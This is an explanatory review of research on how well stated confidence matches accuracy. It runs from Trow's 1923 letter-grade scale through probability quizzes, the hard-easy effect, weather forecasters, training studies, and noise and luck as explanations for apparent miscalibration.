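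Over 648 judgements, the performers were right 98% of the time when they marked A, 81% for B, 73% for C and 59% for D. Higher marks also went with larger changes in time. The average difference from the usual time was 10.8% for A judgements, 5.2% for B, 3.2% for C and 1.9% for D. The performers needed less evidence to be confident of a good round than of a bad one. Their A judgements of "better" went with an average improvement of 8.4%, and their A judgements of "worse" with an average slowdown of 13.3%.

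A second experiment tested whether performers knew something about their own work that an onlooker didn't. Four people performed four tasks, and the person timing each performance also judged it before looking at the stopwatch. Over 3,200 judgements, the percentages right were 92, 73, 63 and 60. Performers were right about 70% of the time and witnesses about 65%, so most of what the performers knew was available to anyone watching. This fits the performers' reports that they relied mainly on the speed and smoothness of the work and on specific slips. A person's confidence can therefore be informative even without special access to their own mind.

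### Trow's scale and twelve tasks

Trow tested 42 psychology students at Columbia University in the spring of 1923. There were sixteen tests, twelve of which had answers that could be checked, and most called for about twenty judgements. The subjects kept a card in front of them that defined the marks:

- **A** meant absolute certainty, as certain as that two plus two equals four, with "no thought of error".
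- **B** meant reasonably sure, enough to bet on the answer but not to stake everything.
- **C** meant only slightly certain, and ready to accept that a contrary view might be better.
- **D** meant a mere guess, "a fifty-fifty proposition", such as whether New York City has an even number of people.

The twelve checkable tasks produced 10,080 answers:

| Mark | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
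| A | 5,037 | 4,569 | 90.7% |
| B | 2,470 | 1,802 | 73.0% |
| C | 1,713 | 1,055 | 61.6% |
| D | 860 | 464 | 54.0% |

The AUROC for these totals is about 0.71, compared with 0.64 for Peirce's marks, but part of that comes from pooling the tasks. If people mostly give A on an easy task and D on a hard one, the pooled marks will separate right answers from wrong ones even if they don't within either task.

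The results for the separate tasks look much less orderly. This table leaves out the task of recalling words from an earlier list, where nearly everyone was highly confident and 96.0% of the A answers were right.

| Task | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching samples of handwriting | 98.4% | 93.6% | 79.3% | 58.3% |
| Repeating strings of digits | 96.7% | 79.5% | 63.3% | 51.5% |
| Recognising words seen earlier | 96.4% | 75.2% | 57.3% | 40.6% |
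| Comparing lines | 93.1% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| Adding | 93.0% | 84.2% | 66.7% | 82.7% |
| Comparing weights | 91.8% | 79.6% | 65.0% | 58.3% |
| Judging one's own speed and strength | 83.1% | 73.1% | 68.8% | 55.5% |
| Choosing the best version of a poem | 83.1% | 54.3% | 50.5% | 36.7% |
| Spotting misspelled words | 82.6% | 64.8% | 57.7% | 49.1% |
| Listing the largest cities and states | 80.9% | 42.2% | 34.7% | 25.8% |
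| Spotting logical fallacies | 73.6% | 62.0% | 61.9% | 43.1% |

Within each task, accuracy falls with each lower mark, except for D on addition, which Trow attributed to too few people having used it. Marks are a much weaker guide to accuracy across tasks. The subjects were right more often when "reasonably sure" about handwriting than when "absolutely certain" about geography. Recalibrating the marks from the totals would set every B at 73%, which is 21 points too low for handwriting and 31 points too high for geography.

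Some of the answer keys were also less reliable than they appear in the table. For the poems, the poet's own version counted as the right answer. In the test of speed and strength, subjects had to say whether they had beaten the average for college students, and Trow had trouble finding an agreed average. He also marked every answer to a few questions about future trials as right.

### Why the end points matter

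Peirce's mark of 3 meant only as much confidence as one would have about such sensations. It did not correspond to a particular probability, so he could not have been called overconfident if 80% of his 3s had been right. Hollingworth labelled his top mark "absolutely certain", and Trow's card later defined an A as being as sure as one is that two plus two equals four. A subject who is that sure is claiming a probability of 100%, or very close to it. Trow's subjects were wrong on 468 of their 5,037 A answers, so by the card's definition they were overconfident in those answers by about nine percentage points.

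Mistakes can only lower the accuracy of A answers, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%. A misread question or a slip in writing down the mark would therefore also look like overconfidence. But such slips should occur in every task, and only 1.6% of the A answers on handwriting were wrong, against 26.4% on logical fallacies. Carelessness therefore explains little of the high error rate on logical fallacies, unless it was peculiar to that task.

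The subjects may have used A loosely, for anything they felt very sure of. They gave it to half of all their answers, which is a lot if A meant being as certain as that two plus two is four. On the other hand, Trow reports that subjects often said they were "absolutely positive" when giving an A. He had them imagine bets when choosing between the lower marks, but nobody staked any money, so the experiment can't rule out a loose private meaning. Because the instructions defined A explicitly, a subject who meant less by it was not following them.

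The bottom of the scale worked less well. D was defined as both "a mere guess" and "fifty-fifty", which mean the same thing when there are two possible answers, as with the lines and weights. But a blind guess at one of the five states with the smallest population has less than a fifty-fifty chance of being right, so a subject who marked it D was following only the first description. The 25.8% for geography therefore isn't evidence of overconfidence.

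On the lines, where a guess had a 50% chance of being right, 71.6% of the D answers were correct. Trow suggested that people mind admitting ignorance less about a sensation than about a more intellectual matter. If so, people marked D for many answers on the lines that they would have marked C in a spelling test to avoid looking foolish.

B and C had no stated probability, so the scale can't give a single overconfidence figure for the whole experiment. If A means 100%, D means 50%, and B and C lie anywhere between, mean confidence could be anything from 75% to 96%, while the subjects were right 78% of the time. They were overconfident when certain, but the marks don't show whether they were overconfident overall.

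### Confident people and confident answers

To compare people, Trow gave each A four points, each B three, each C two and each D one, and added up each subject's points over the twelve tasks. He then ranked the subjects by confidence and by achievement. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.03, so the more confident subjects did no better than the others.

This doesn't conflict with the finding that confident answers were more often right. A bold subject may mark most answers A and a cautious one may mark most B, while both give lower marks to the answers they get wrong. Cattell and Fullerton had found the same combination with weights and lights. One would also expect it if Peirce and Jastrow's "index of confidence" varied from person to person independently of skill. But with only 42 subjects, the true correlation could easily lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.3.

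Trow assumed that each mark meant the same to everyone. He thought this was probably safe for A and D, but allowed that B and C might vary a little. He published the accuracy of each mark by task but not by person, so readers can't check whether his definitions narrowed the wide differences that Griffing found.

Trow ranked the subjects on each of the sixteen tests to check whether the same people were confident on all of them. Two subjects came first on one test and last on another. On average, a subject's highest and lowest ranks were 33 places apart, out of a possible 41. Trow concluded that any single test of confidence was "futile" as a measure of a general trait.

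That goes too far, because people do seem to have had a general tendency to give high or low marks, although one task was not enough to reveal it reliably. Total confidence on the twelve checkable tasks had a correlation of 0.54 with confidence on the other four tests, which mostly asked for opinions. The average gap of 33 places between a person's highest and lowest ranks is only slightly smaller than the 37 or so expected if the rankings were unrelated, since sixteen tests give everyone sixteen chances at an unusually high or low rank. But a gap between two extremes is a poor way to detect a moderate tendency.

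Later experiments suggest that the tendency to be similarly confident across tasks depends on what subjects think is at stake. According to Simpson's *Confidence, Dogmatism, Dissonance, and Response Set* (1965), Johnson found in 1939 that people's confidence on three sensory tasks was related to their confidence on a vocabulary test. Klein and Schoenfeld then told one group that they were taking important intelligence tests that would go on record, and another that they were only pretending to take the tests while observing the other students. Confidence carried over from task to task only in the first group. If worry about looking stupid can raise someone's marks on every task, the marks partly reflect how people want to appear, not only how accurate they think they are.

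### Trow's assumption about difficulty

Trow recognized an obvious objection to his comparison of tasks, that answers marked A might have been less reliable in geography simply because the questions were harder. He replied that harder questions would lead people to give fewer As and more Ds, but answers with a given mark would still be right about as often as before. He called this reasonable, admitted that his experiment did not test it, and left it for a later investigation.

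The assumption requires that if a harder test reduces the number of right answers marked A, it reduces the number of wrong ones in the same proportion. Suppose a subject marks 60 answers A on an easy test, and 54 of them, or 90%, are right and 6 are wrong. On a harder test the subject knows fewer answers, and the number of right As falls by half, to 27. For 90% of the As to be right again, the number of wrong As must also fall by half, to 3. But harder questions don't necessarily produce fewer wrong As, and questions that are hard because they are misleading may produce more. If there are still 6 wrong As, only 82% of the As are right.

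Some earlier evidence already went against Trow. Peirce and Jastrow had found that answers with the same mark were right more often when the difference in weight was larger. Strong (1912), whose work Trow cites on another point, had people pick out advertisements they had seen before, from series of different lengths. Hollingworth reports that the relationship between Strong's three grades of confidence changed with each successive series, and so with the difficulty of the task. Hollingworth had also warned that the accuracy of his own four marks depended partly on difficulty.

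Trow's table suggests that accuracy at a given mark depends partly on how difficult the task is. The handwriting test, which he thought had probably been too easy, had the highest accuracy of the eleven tasks at both A and B. This isn't conclusive, because handwriting differs from geography in much more than difficulty. A proper test would vary the difficulty within one kind of question. Later psychologists did this using confidence stated as percentages, and found that difficulty matters a great deal.

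## Percentages checked against quiz answers and forecasts

Trow could report that 73% of the answers his subjects marked B, or "reasonably sure", were right, but not whether that was too few, because "reasonably sure" doesn't correspond to a specific percentage. If the subjects had written "90%" instead, their reports would have been 17 points too high. Psychologists began asking for percentages in the 1950s, and could then measure how far reports were off at every level of confidence, not only at the ends of the scale.

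### Instructions that define the numbers

In 1957 the psychologist Joe Adams flashed forty words at ten subjects, showing each word ten times in a row with a little more light each time. After every flash, the subjects wrote down the word they thought they had seen and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. According to Lichtenstein and colleagues, the instructions defined these numbers by the rule for perfect calibration. Unlike Trow's B, "70" therefore had a fixed meaning: 70 percent of the answers given that rating should be correct.

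The subjects were heavily underconfident across the whole scale. But they knew they would soon see the same word again in better light, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suspect that they were saving their high numbers for later, which would mean they weren't using the scale as defined.

In *Realism of confidence judgments*, Adams and Adams (1961) applied the method to perception, movement and recall. Subjects learning nonsense syllables were very overconfident after one trial and less so after sixteen. Among 56 psychology students taking a final exam, those who feared failure more tended to be worse calibrated (the correlation was 0.36), but fear was not related to how much they knew or to whether they were overconfident or underconfident. When Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed the field in 1976, they found that none of the later authors had cited the paper.

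People who state their confidence as a percentage still rely on a private scale. According to Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), they start from "feelings of doubt" and only then arrive at a number.

### The two-choice quiz

In the standard experiment of the 1970s, subjects answered general-knowledge questions with two options and stated a probability from 50% to 100% that each answer was right. Hazard and Peterson (1973) gave fifty such questions to forty members of the armed forces at the Defense Intelligence School, asking, for example, whether *Playboy* or *Time* had the larger circulation in 1970. The subjects were substantially overconfident, and it made no difference whether they answered in probabilities or in odds. Lichtenstein got much the same curve from 19 of her colleagues at the Oregon Research Institute, as did Phillips and Wright from British undergraduates, using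 different questions.

Accuracy is typically close to stated confidence at 50%, but it rises more slowly than confidence does, so the gap is widest when people are most confident. Koriat and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in several formats and report that people were wrong about 20% of the time when they called an answer absolutely certain.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then varied the difficulty in a series of experiments published in 1977. In the hard tasks, subjects looked at small sketches and said whether a European or an Asian child had drawn them, or studied a stock's price chart and said whether the price would be higher or lower in three weeks. They were right 53% of the time on the drawings and 47% on the stocks, and their confidence showed no sign of tracking accuracy. A little knowledge helped in another task, where two groups studied ten handwriting samples and then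 judged whether Europeans or Americans had written ten others. The group whose study samples had labels got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group without labels, which got 51%.

Next they gave fifty psychology graduate students general-knowledge questions, and sorted the questions by difficulty and the students by score. The least knowledgeable students were slightly underconfident on the easy questions, where they were right 85% of the time with a mean confidence of 82%. The most knowledgeable students were right 69% of the time on the hard questions, with a mean confidence of 71%. The least knowledgeable students were substantially overconfident on the hard questions, where their mean confidence was still 68%.

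People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which is called the hard-easy effect. They do notice difficulty, since mean confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 across 16 experiments or parts of experiments. But accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%, so people adjusted their confidence by about half as much as they needed to. According to Baranski and Petrusic, people become underconfident when they get more than about 80% of the questions right.

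Perhaps a hard question feels different when it sits among easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff checked this by giving 48 new subjects a test of fifty hard questions and 45 others a test of fifty easy ones. The curves were essentially the same as before. Trow's assumption, that answers with a given mark would be right about as often on a harder test, therefore fails for percentages. (What causes the effect is another matter. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the ends of the scale and to statistical regression.)

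Expertise made little difference to calibration when questions were equally hard. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students fifty questions on psychology and fifty on general knowledge, expecting them to be better calibrated on psychology. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on psychology. Graduate students were only slightly better calibrated than undergraduate volunteers on questions that the two groups found equally hard.

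The error rate for answers people are certain of can also be much lower than 20%. In 1974, Sieber gave 20 students a classroom exam on a course they had just taken. They put 100% on one of the four options in 77% of their responses, and 98.7% of those answers were right.

### Odds of a million to one

Percentages make it hard to distinguish between very high levels of confidence. Someone who is wrong once in a hundred times and someone who is wrong once in a million will both write something close to 100%. *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977) avoided this problem by asking for odds, with no upper limit. In one experiment, subjects judged which of two causes of death was more common, then gave the odds that they were right.

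When subjects gave odds of 100:1 that an answer was correct, they should have been right about 99% of the time, but they were right only 73% of the time. At odds from 10,000:1 to 1,000,000:1, they were right about 85% to 90% of the time, which corresponds to odds of about 6:1 to 9:1. Accuracy did rise with the stated odds, but when the stated odds increased 10,000-fold, from 100:1 to 1,000,000:1, the actual odds rose only from about 3:1 to about 9:1.

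One could put this down to unfamiliarity with odds. Few people have any practical use for a number like 100,000 to 1, and a subject may write it to mean "very sure indeed". So the experimenters offered a bet. It covered every answer to which a subject had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. The subject would pay a dollar for each one that was wrong, and would win a dollar about once for every fifty such answers, by a random draw. Anyone whose odds were honest and accurate would at least break even. Thirteen of 19 subjects agreed to play, and 12% of the answers in question were wrong, about six times as many as odds of 50 to 1 allow. (The experimenters didn't collect the money.)

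A subject who wrote "50 to 1" loosely, while privately expecting to be wrong one time in eight, should have turned the bet down. Most subjects accepted it, which suggests that they thought they were more reliable than they were. The evidence is limited because a third of the subjects declined, the stakes were small enough that some people may have played for fun, and the bet tested only very confident answers. Someone could be mistaken about those answers and still use "70%" to mean something other than a 70% chance.

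### Forecasters and clinicians

William Ernest Cooke became the first Government Astronomer of Western Australia in 1896, and his duties included forecasting the weather. He later claimed that about 90% of his forecasts were entirely correct, 8% or 9% partly correct, and the rest wrong. Hutchison (1980), in *William Ernest Cooke, first government astronomer*, points out that this claim is hard to interpret because its meaning depends on how specific the forecasts were and how large an area they covered.

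Cooke's weights are more useful. In 1906 he proposed attaching a number to each prediction to show how likely he thought it was, and reported on 1,951 predictions that he had treated this way:

| Weight | Cooke's description | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | almost certain to be verified | 98.5% |
| 4 | normal probability | 93.8% |
| 3 | doubtful | 78.7% |

For most of the twentieth century, meteorologists took this to be the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in weather forecasts, although Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that earlier work has come to light. The weights rank the predictions correctly, but they are not probabilities. Cooke's "doubtful" predictions came true nearly four times in five, so they seem underconfident unless he meant doubtful by his own standards. Perth's summers are also very dry, so a forecaster there can be right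 about rain on many days without much skill.

American forecasters were using percentages by the 1950s. In 1951, eight professionals in Salt Lake City attached probabilities to 1,095 forecasts of rain or snow, and their numbers were too high over most of the scale. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the forecasters were hedging, because people are more forgiving when they carry an umbrella they don't need than when they get soaked without one. If so, the percentages partly reflected this caution as well as how likely the forecasters thought rain or snow was.

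By the late 1960s the results were much better. The US Weather Bureau collected precipitation forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. In a sample of more than 16,800 forecasts for the period immediately ahead, the stated probability differed from the frequency of rain by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 5 points for forecasts two periods further ahead. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for temperatures as well as rain.

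Even for weather forecasts, measured calibration depends on how outcomes are scored. For 6,110 forecasts from Hartford, Connecticut, it was unclear whether the forecasters had meant to count a trace of precipitation, less than a hundredth of an inch, as precipitation. The probabilities for six-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces counted, but too high if they didn't. Those for twelve-hour periods were very well calibrated if traces didn't count, but too low if they did.

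Physicians did far worse in a study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981). Nine physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough, and X-rays showed which patients had it. When the physicians gave their highest estimates, around 88%, fewer than 20% of the patients had pneumonia. Some of this may be the umbrella problem again, since missing pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

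More information can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes an experiment in which Stuart Oskamp gave clinical psychologists and students the life story of a man called Joseph Kidd in four parts. After each part, they answered the same five-option questions about his personality. Their mean confidence rose from 33% after the first part to 53% after the last, while accuracy stayed below 30%.

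### Why forecasters do better than quiz-takers

Weather forecasters answer the same question every day and learn the answer within hours, while quiz-takers answer a different question each time, and in most experiments nobody tells them how they did. Forecasters also have a base rate. If it rains on a fifth of April days, 20% is a sensible forecast before they look at the day's conditions. Few people know what share of two-choice questions about magazine circulation they usually get right. Allan Murphy, the meteorologist behind much of this work, credited the forecasters' improvement to their years of experience with probabilities and to their doing their real jobs rather than taking part in an experiment.

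Apart from any effect on skill, feedback lets people adjust for errors that share a cause. Suppose one wrong belief about geography leads someone to miss ten questions. If they learn the answer to each question before the next one, they can lower their confidence after the second or third mistake. Otherwise, they will make all ten errors with high confidence. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that people whose probabilities are consistent should always expect to be calibrated if they know all previous outcomes. Without feedback, on a set of events that they regard as interchangeable, they should expect to be calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. A reasonable person could therefore expect to be miscalibrated on a quiz without feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein nonetheless thought that the earlier findings of overconfidence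 probably still held.

Feedback and repetition can't be the whole story, however. In an experiment by Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), 150 Israeli students estimated the chances of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as whether Nixon would meet Mao at least once. They had no training, no experience with probabilities and no expertise in foreign affairs. Apart from their answers at 0% and 100% and a dip at 70%, the curve for their 1,921 estimates was remarkably close to the diagonal. (Lichtenstein and colleagues, at a loss to explain it, asked whether the ability was peculiar to Israelis.)

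Baranski and Petrusic report a consensus that people are less likely to be overconfident about future events than about past ones. But people can still be overconfident when they forecast stock prices. Staël von Holstein (1972) asked people to spread their probability over five ranges for how a stock would move. They put all of it on one range in only 40 of 7,896 cases, and were right in 12 of those 40.

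### What feedback training changed

If feedback makes forecasters good, it should also help ordinary subjects. In 1958 the Adamses had people judge 156 pairs of words per session as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed 14 of them their own calibration curves after each of five sessions. By the last day, the average gap between confidence and accuracy had shrunk for 13 of the 14, and the mean reduction was 48%. In six control subjects, who saw only a tally of how often they had used each confidence level, the gap grew by 36%.

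The Adamses then tested whether the skill carried over to a new task. Eight subjects received calibration feedback for four days while judging the share of blue dots in a pattern, the truth of general statements, and the heaviness of weights they lifted blindfolded. On the fifth day they judged word pairs and had a smaller gap than eight people who had done the same tasks without feedback.

Oskamp's 1962 study of clinical judgement shows that better calibration can come from quite different changes. Undergraduates looked at 200 personality-test profiles of hospital patients, decided whether each patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons, and gave a probability. Half of them then learned four simple rules for reading the profiles, with feedback on whether their answers were right. The others saw their calibration curves and discussed how to improve them. The last column shows Oskamp's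 calibration score, an average gap like ECE.

| Training | Mean confidence | Share right | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| In reading the profiles | 78% before, 78% after | 67% before, 73% after | 0.17 before, 0.10 after |
| In calibration | 78% before, 74% after | 68% before, 68% after | 0.15 before, 0.11 after |

The students in the first row got better at the task, while their stated confidence stayed the same. Those in the second row learned nothing about the patients but lowered their stated confidence. Someone who saw only the calibration scores would think the two courses had taught much the same thing.

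The hard-easy effect complicates training further. Oskamp's undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinicians were all overconfident overall, but on the easy profiles they were right 87% of the time with a mean confidence of 83%. Teaching them to lower their confidence would have worsened their calibration on those profiles. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that trainers might have to use hard and easy tasks separately.

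People can also learn the wrong lesson from a test by chance. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 20% when the true rate is 35%, and 80% when it is 70%. On a test of 100 questions, such a person's chance of looking perfectly calibrated can be as high as one in two.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, ran eleven much longer sessions, each with 200 judgements followed by detailed feedback. Calibration improved, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with three sessions gave the same pattern. About a third of the subjects already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

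Improvement after a single session suggests that people were correcting their numbers, since their sense of what they know is unlikely to sharpen that quickly. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) took a similar view of the whole literature in *Categorical Confidence*. They wrote that few corrective procedures had worked, and that people may have got hints from the successful ones about which way to move their numbers without getting a better sense of what they knew. If so, trained people are recalibrating their own numbers mentally. This helps on tasks where their old numbers were wrong by about the same amount, but on other tasks it may do nothing or do harm.

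### The dispute over sensory judgements

Judgments rated 0 for confidence in Peirce and Jastrow's experiment were right more often than chance, and Adams's subjects were underconfident about flashed words. In 1980 the psychologist Robyn Dawes suggested that this was because people overrate their intellects but don't realise how accurate their senses are. He found the usual overconfidence on a knowledge task but in only one of four perceptual experiments. Gideon Keren's 1988 experiments also showed overconfidence for knowledge but not for perception.

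Björkman, Juslin and Winman (1993) argued that underconfidence is practically unavoidable in sensory discrimination. In their theory, confidence grows with how different two stimuli feel, and people are right more often than that feeling suggests. They found the predicted underconfidence, and 160 trials with feedback did not remove it.

Baranski and Petrusic suspected that difficulty was the real cause. Keren had found less underconfidence at the harder of two levels in an eyesight test, which was consistent with this. To test the idea, the pair varied difficulty within a single sensory task. Ten graduate students spent five 90-minute sessions comparing how far two short lines were from a marker between them. On the easiest trials, one distance was about 10% longer than the other, and on the hardest about 3%. The students were underconfident on easy comparisons and overconfident on hard ones,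 as people are with general knowledge.

Clarke reported an earlier result of this kind in 1960. Listeners identified spoken words through noise after twelve practice tests in which they checked their own calibration. They looked well calibrated on average, but were overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about clear ones.

Baranski and Petrusic's finding rules out the claim that sensory judgements are always underconfident, but it doesn't show that sensory and trivia judgements are alike in every way. A sensory experiment alone can't show whether people who are right 75% of the time on lines are as confident as people who are right 75% of the time on trivia. The older studies also support underconfidence less clearly than Baranski and Petrusic suggest. They describe accuracy in the classic studies as very near 100% when subjects reported certainty, but Trow's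 subjects were wrong on 7% of their A answers about lines and 8% of those about weights.

Unusually, their scale ran from 0% to 100%, because people in pilot studies had complained that they sometimes knew they had just made a mistake but had no way to report it. The subjects used numbers below 50% on about a tenth of the trials, and these reports of error were accurate. Some of Henmon's subjects may have used "doubtful" in the same way.

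Feedback had a different effect here than in Oskamp's classroom. Telling people after each trial whether they were right improved their resolution on difficult comparisons but not their calibration. The Adamses and Oskamp had shown people their calibration curves, which make it obvious when 90% should be 80%, whereas people told only whether each answer was right have to work that out themselves.

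### Three things that "overconfidence" can mean

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, complained that psychologists used the same word for three different mistakes. Take someone who has just finished a ten-question quiz and got six right:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that they got eight right.
- **Overplacement** is thinking that they did better than most people, when they didn't.
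- **Overprecision** is being too sure of a belief, for instance by being 99% certain that their score is seven, eight or nine.

The percentage test can't detect overplacement, because it involves no comparison with other people. It detects overestimation and overprecision but doesn't distinguish between them. Someone who states 80% confidence in each of ten answers implies that about eight are right and also reports how certain they are of each one. If only six are right, the result can be described as either overestimation or overprecision.

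Overplacement can even go in the opposite direction. On hard quizzes, Moore and Healy's participants tended to overestimate their scores but think they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, they tended to underestimate their scores but think they had done better than others. So someone who scores as highly overconfident on the percentage test may well believe that everyone else did better.

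To measure overprecision by itself, experimenters ask about quantities. A subject might give two values for the shortest distance from England to Australia, one that they think has only a 1% chance of being too high and one that they think has only a 1% chance of being too low. The true value should fall outside such ranges 2% of the time. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, it fell outside 20% to 50% of the time, a far larger error than most quiz questions produce.

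*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* describes a test in which nobody has to state a probability, so it doesn't depend on people knowing what a 1% chance means. Subjects estimated a quantity when the penalty for guessing too high was larger than for guessing too low, or the reverse. The less certain people are, the further they should shift their estimates away from the side with the larger penalty. The subjects shifted less than their knowledge warranted. Like the bet on 50-to-1 answers, this is evidence that people act on too much certainty as well as stating it.

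### Larger samples

Most of these experiments used a few dozen students. The Confidence Database, which Rahnev, Desender and colleagues published in 2020, pools 145 data sets with more than 8,700 participants and almost four million trials. As with Henmon's lines, people are less confident in answers that took them longer. The database is less helpful for studying calibration than its size suggests, because many of its experiments asked for a rating on a scale of a few points, which has the same problem as Trow's B.

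Recent work on experts supports Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's finding that people who know more about a subject aren't much better at recognizing the limits of their knowledge. Yuhan Han and David Dunning (2024) quizzed experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. According to the John Templeton Foundation, the experts were less overconfident on average because they got more answers right and were rightly confident about those. When the experts were wrong, they were at least as confident as non-experts who were wrong.

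Political scientists disagree about whether such results apply to people who make decisions about war. Realists usually assume that officials weigh uncertainty rationally, while political psychologists expect them to be too certain, and so too ready to start wars they will lose. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, asked about 2,000 national security officials for probabilities, checked their answers, and found that they were strongly overconfident. Like weather forecasters, these officials judge uncertain events as part of their job, but they seldom give a numerical probability and learn the next day whether they were right.

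## How noise, question choice and a private scale can produce miscalibration

In most quiz experiments, accuracy rises more slowly than stated confidence, so the calibration curve is too flat. The obvious explanation is that people misjudge how much they know, but from 1980 onwards psychologists worked out three others. People's reports may contain random error, experimenters may have picked misleading questions, or people may use a private scale and fail to adjust it when the questions get harder. Much of the evidence is arithmetic and simulation, which can show what curve an explanation would produce, but not whether the explanation is true of real people.

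### Random error in the reports

By the 1990s, two lines of research had reached opposite conclusions. When experimenters knew the correct probabilities and averaged people's estimates of each one, the estimates were too cautious. When other researchers averaged the accuracy of answers at each level of stated confidence, people looked overconfident. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data by averaging both ways. They then reproduced both results with a model in which each report is a true judgement plus a random error.

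For example, suppose a subject's answers have a 60%, 70% or 80% chance of being right, and the three kinds are equally common. The subject senses these chances correctly, but each report is equally likely to be 10 points too low, exactly right or 10 points too high.

| Report | True chances behind it | Share right | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 1/9 |
| 60% | 60% or 70% | 65% | 2/9 |
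| 70% | 60%, 70% or 80% | 70% | 3/9 |
| 80% | 70% or 80% | 75% | 2/9 |
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 1/9 |

A report of 90% can only come from an 80% answer with an upward error, so these answers are right 80% of the time. Likewise, a report of 50% can only come from a 60% answer, so these answers are right 60% of the time. The curve is therefore half as steep as it should be, and the subject looks overconfident when reporting high confidence and underconfident when reporting low confidence.

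If we instead average the reports at each true chance, every average is correct. Answers with an 80% chance of being right get reports of 70%, 80% and 90%, which average 80%. Reports for answers with a 60% chance average 60%, and those for answers with a 70% chance average 70%.

Average reports can look too cautious near the ends of the scale, where errors can only move a report toward the middle. If an answer is certain to be right and the subject writes 100% whenever the error would have raised the report to 110%, the average report is about 97%.

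The calibration curve and averaging by true chance are both valid ways to judge the reports, but no choice of numbers can make both results perfect unless the noise disappears. Suppose the subject knows about the errors and corrects for them, writing 80% in place of 90%, 75% in place of 80%, and so on down the table. The calibration curve is now perfect. But answers with an 80% chance of being right get an average report of 75%, and those with a 60% chance get 65%, so the subject looks too cautious when reports are averaged by true chance.

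Averaging several people's estimates of the same probability should partly cancel this kind of noise. Ariely and colleagues took up a later version of the theory as a way to get more realistic probabilities from experts.

The theory can't explain why quiz-takers' average confidence is above their accuracy, except near the bottom of the scale. Errors that are as often too low as too high cancel out on average, so mean confidence and accuracy in the example are both 70%. Near the bottom of the scale, a subject who is purely guessing between two options can't report less than 50%, so any error raises the average. Harvey (1997) objected that people who attribute overconfidence to random error seem to mean something quite different by the word from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

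The second kind of averaging is also hard to apply because experimenters rarely know the true chance that a particular answer is right. They usually estimate it by pooling answers, but Budescu and Johnson (2011) warn in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments* that pooling can give unstable estimates or mix up the effects of different variables. Budescu and Johnson recommend estimating the chances from a statistical model instead.

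Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using questions whose true probabilities are known. They told language models a person's sex and current age, then asked them to guess the person's age at death and give the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables provide the true probabilities.

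For the one-year range, eleven models from 2024 and 2025 stated 34.2% confidence on average, when the true chance was 9.6%. Random reporting error alone does not account for this gap, although Michael and colleagues call noise the most parsimonious explanation of the hard-easy effect. Such error could raise the average somewhat, because no report can fall below 0%, but it would have to be enormous to add 25 points. A subject who couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones would also be too confident on the hard ones, but here the question itself gave the width of the range.

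### A hard-easy effect from luck

Bad luck that lowers someone's accuracy also makes them look more overconfident. Juslin and colleagues give an example in which four people all state 75% confidence and would all be right 75% of the time in the long run. On one test, by chance, two of them get 80% right and the other two get 70%. The high scorers look underconfident by five points and the low scorers look overconfident by five. Sorting these people by score produces a perfect hard-easy effect, even though all four are well calibrated in the long run.

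Random error also causes miscalibration near the ends of the scale, because reports there can only err inward. Using almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues estimated that the random error in people's reports had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. They calculated that this error alone would produce about six points of overconfidence on a test where people got half the questions right, and six points of underconfidence on one where they got everything right.

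Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, used half of the questions to measure how hard a topic was and the other half to measure overconfidence, so that a lucky score could not affect both measures. With this split, the hard-easy effect across eight topics was no longer statistically significant.

Juslin and colleagues applied the same method to 17 sets of randomly drawn questions. Before any correction, overconfidence fell by 6.3 points for each ten-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for both luck and the ends of the scale, it fell by 2.0 points, too little to distinguish from zero. They cautioned that applying one correction on top of another can also add their errors together.

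In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle derived the conditions that produce the effect and concluded that nearly all judges will show it in almost any realistic situation. If confidence rises by less than one point for every point of accuracy, overconfidence has to fall as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. Anything that makes confidence respond too weakly to difficulty will produce it, so finding the effect doesn't favour one explanation over another.

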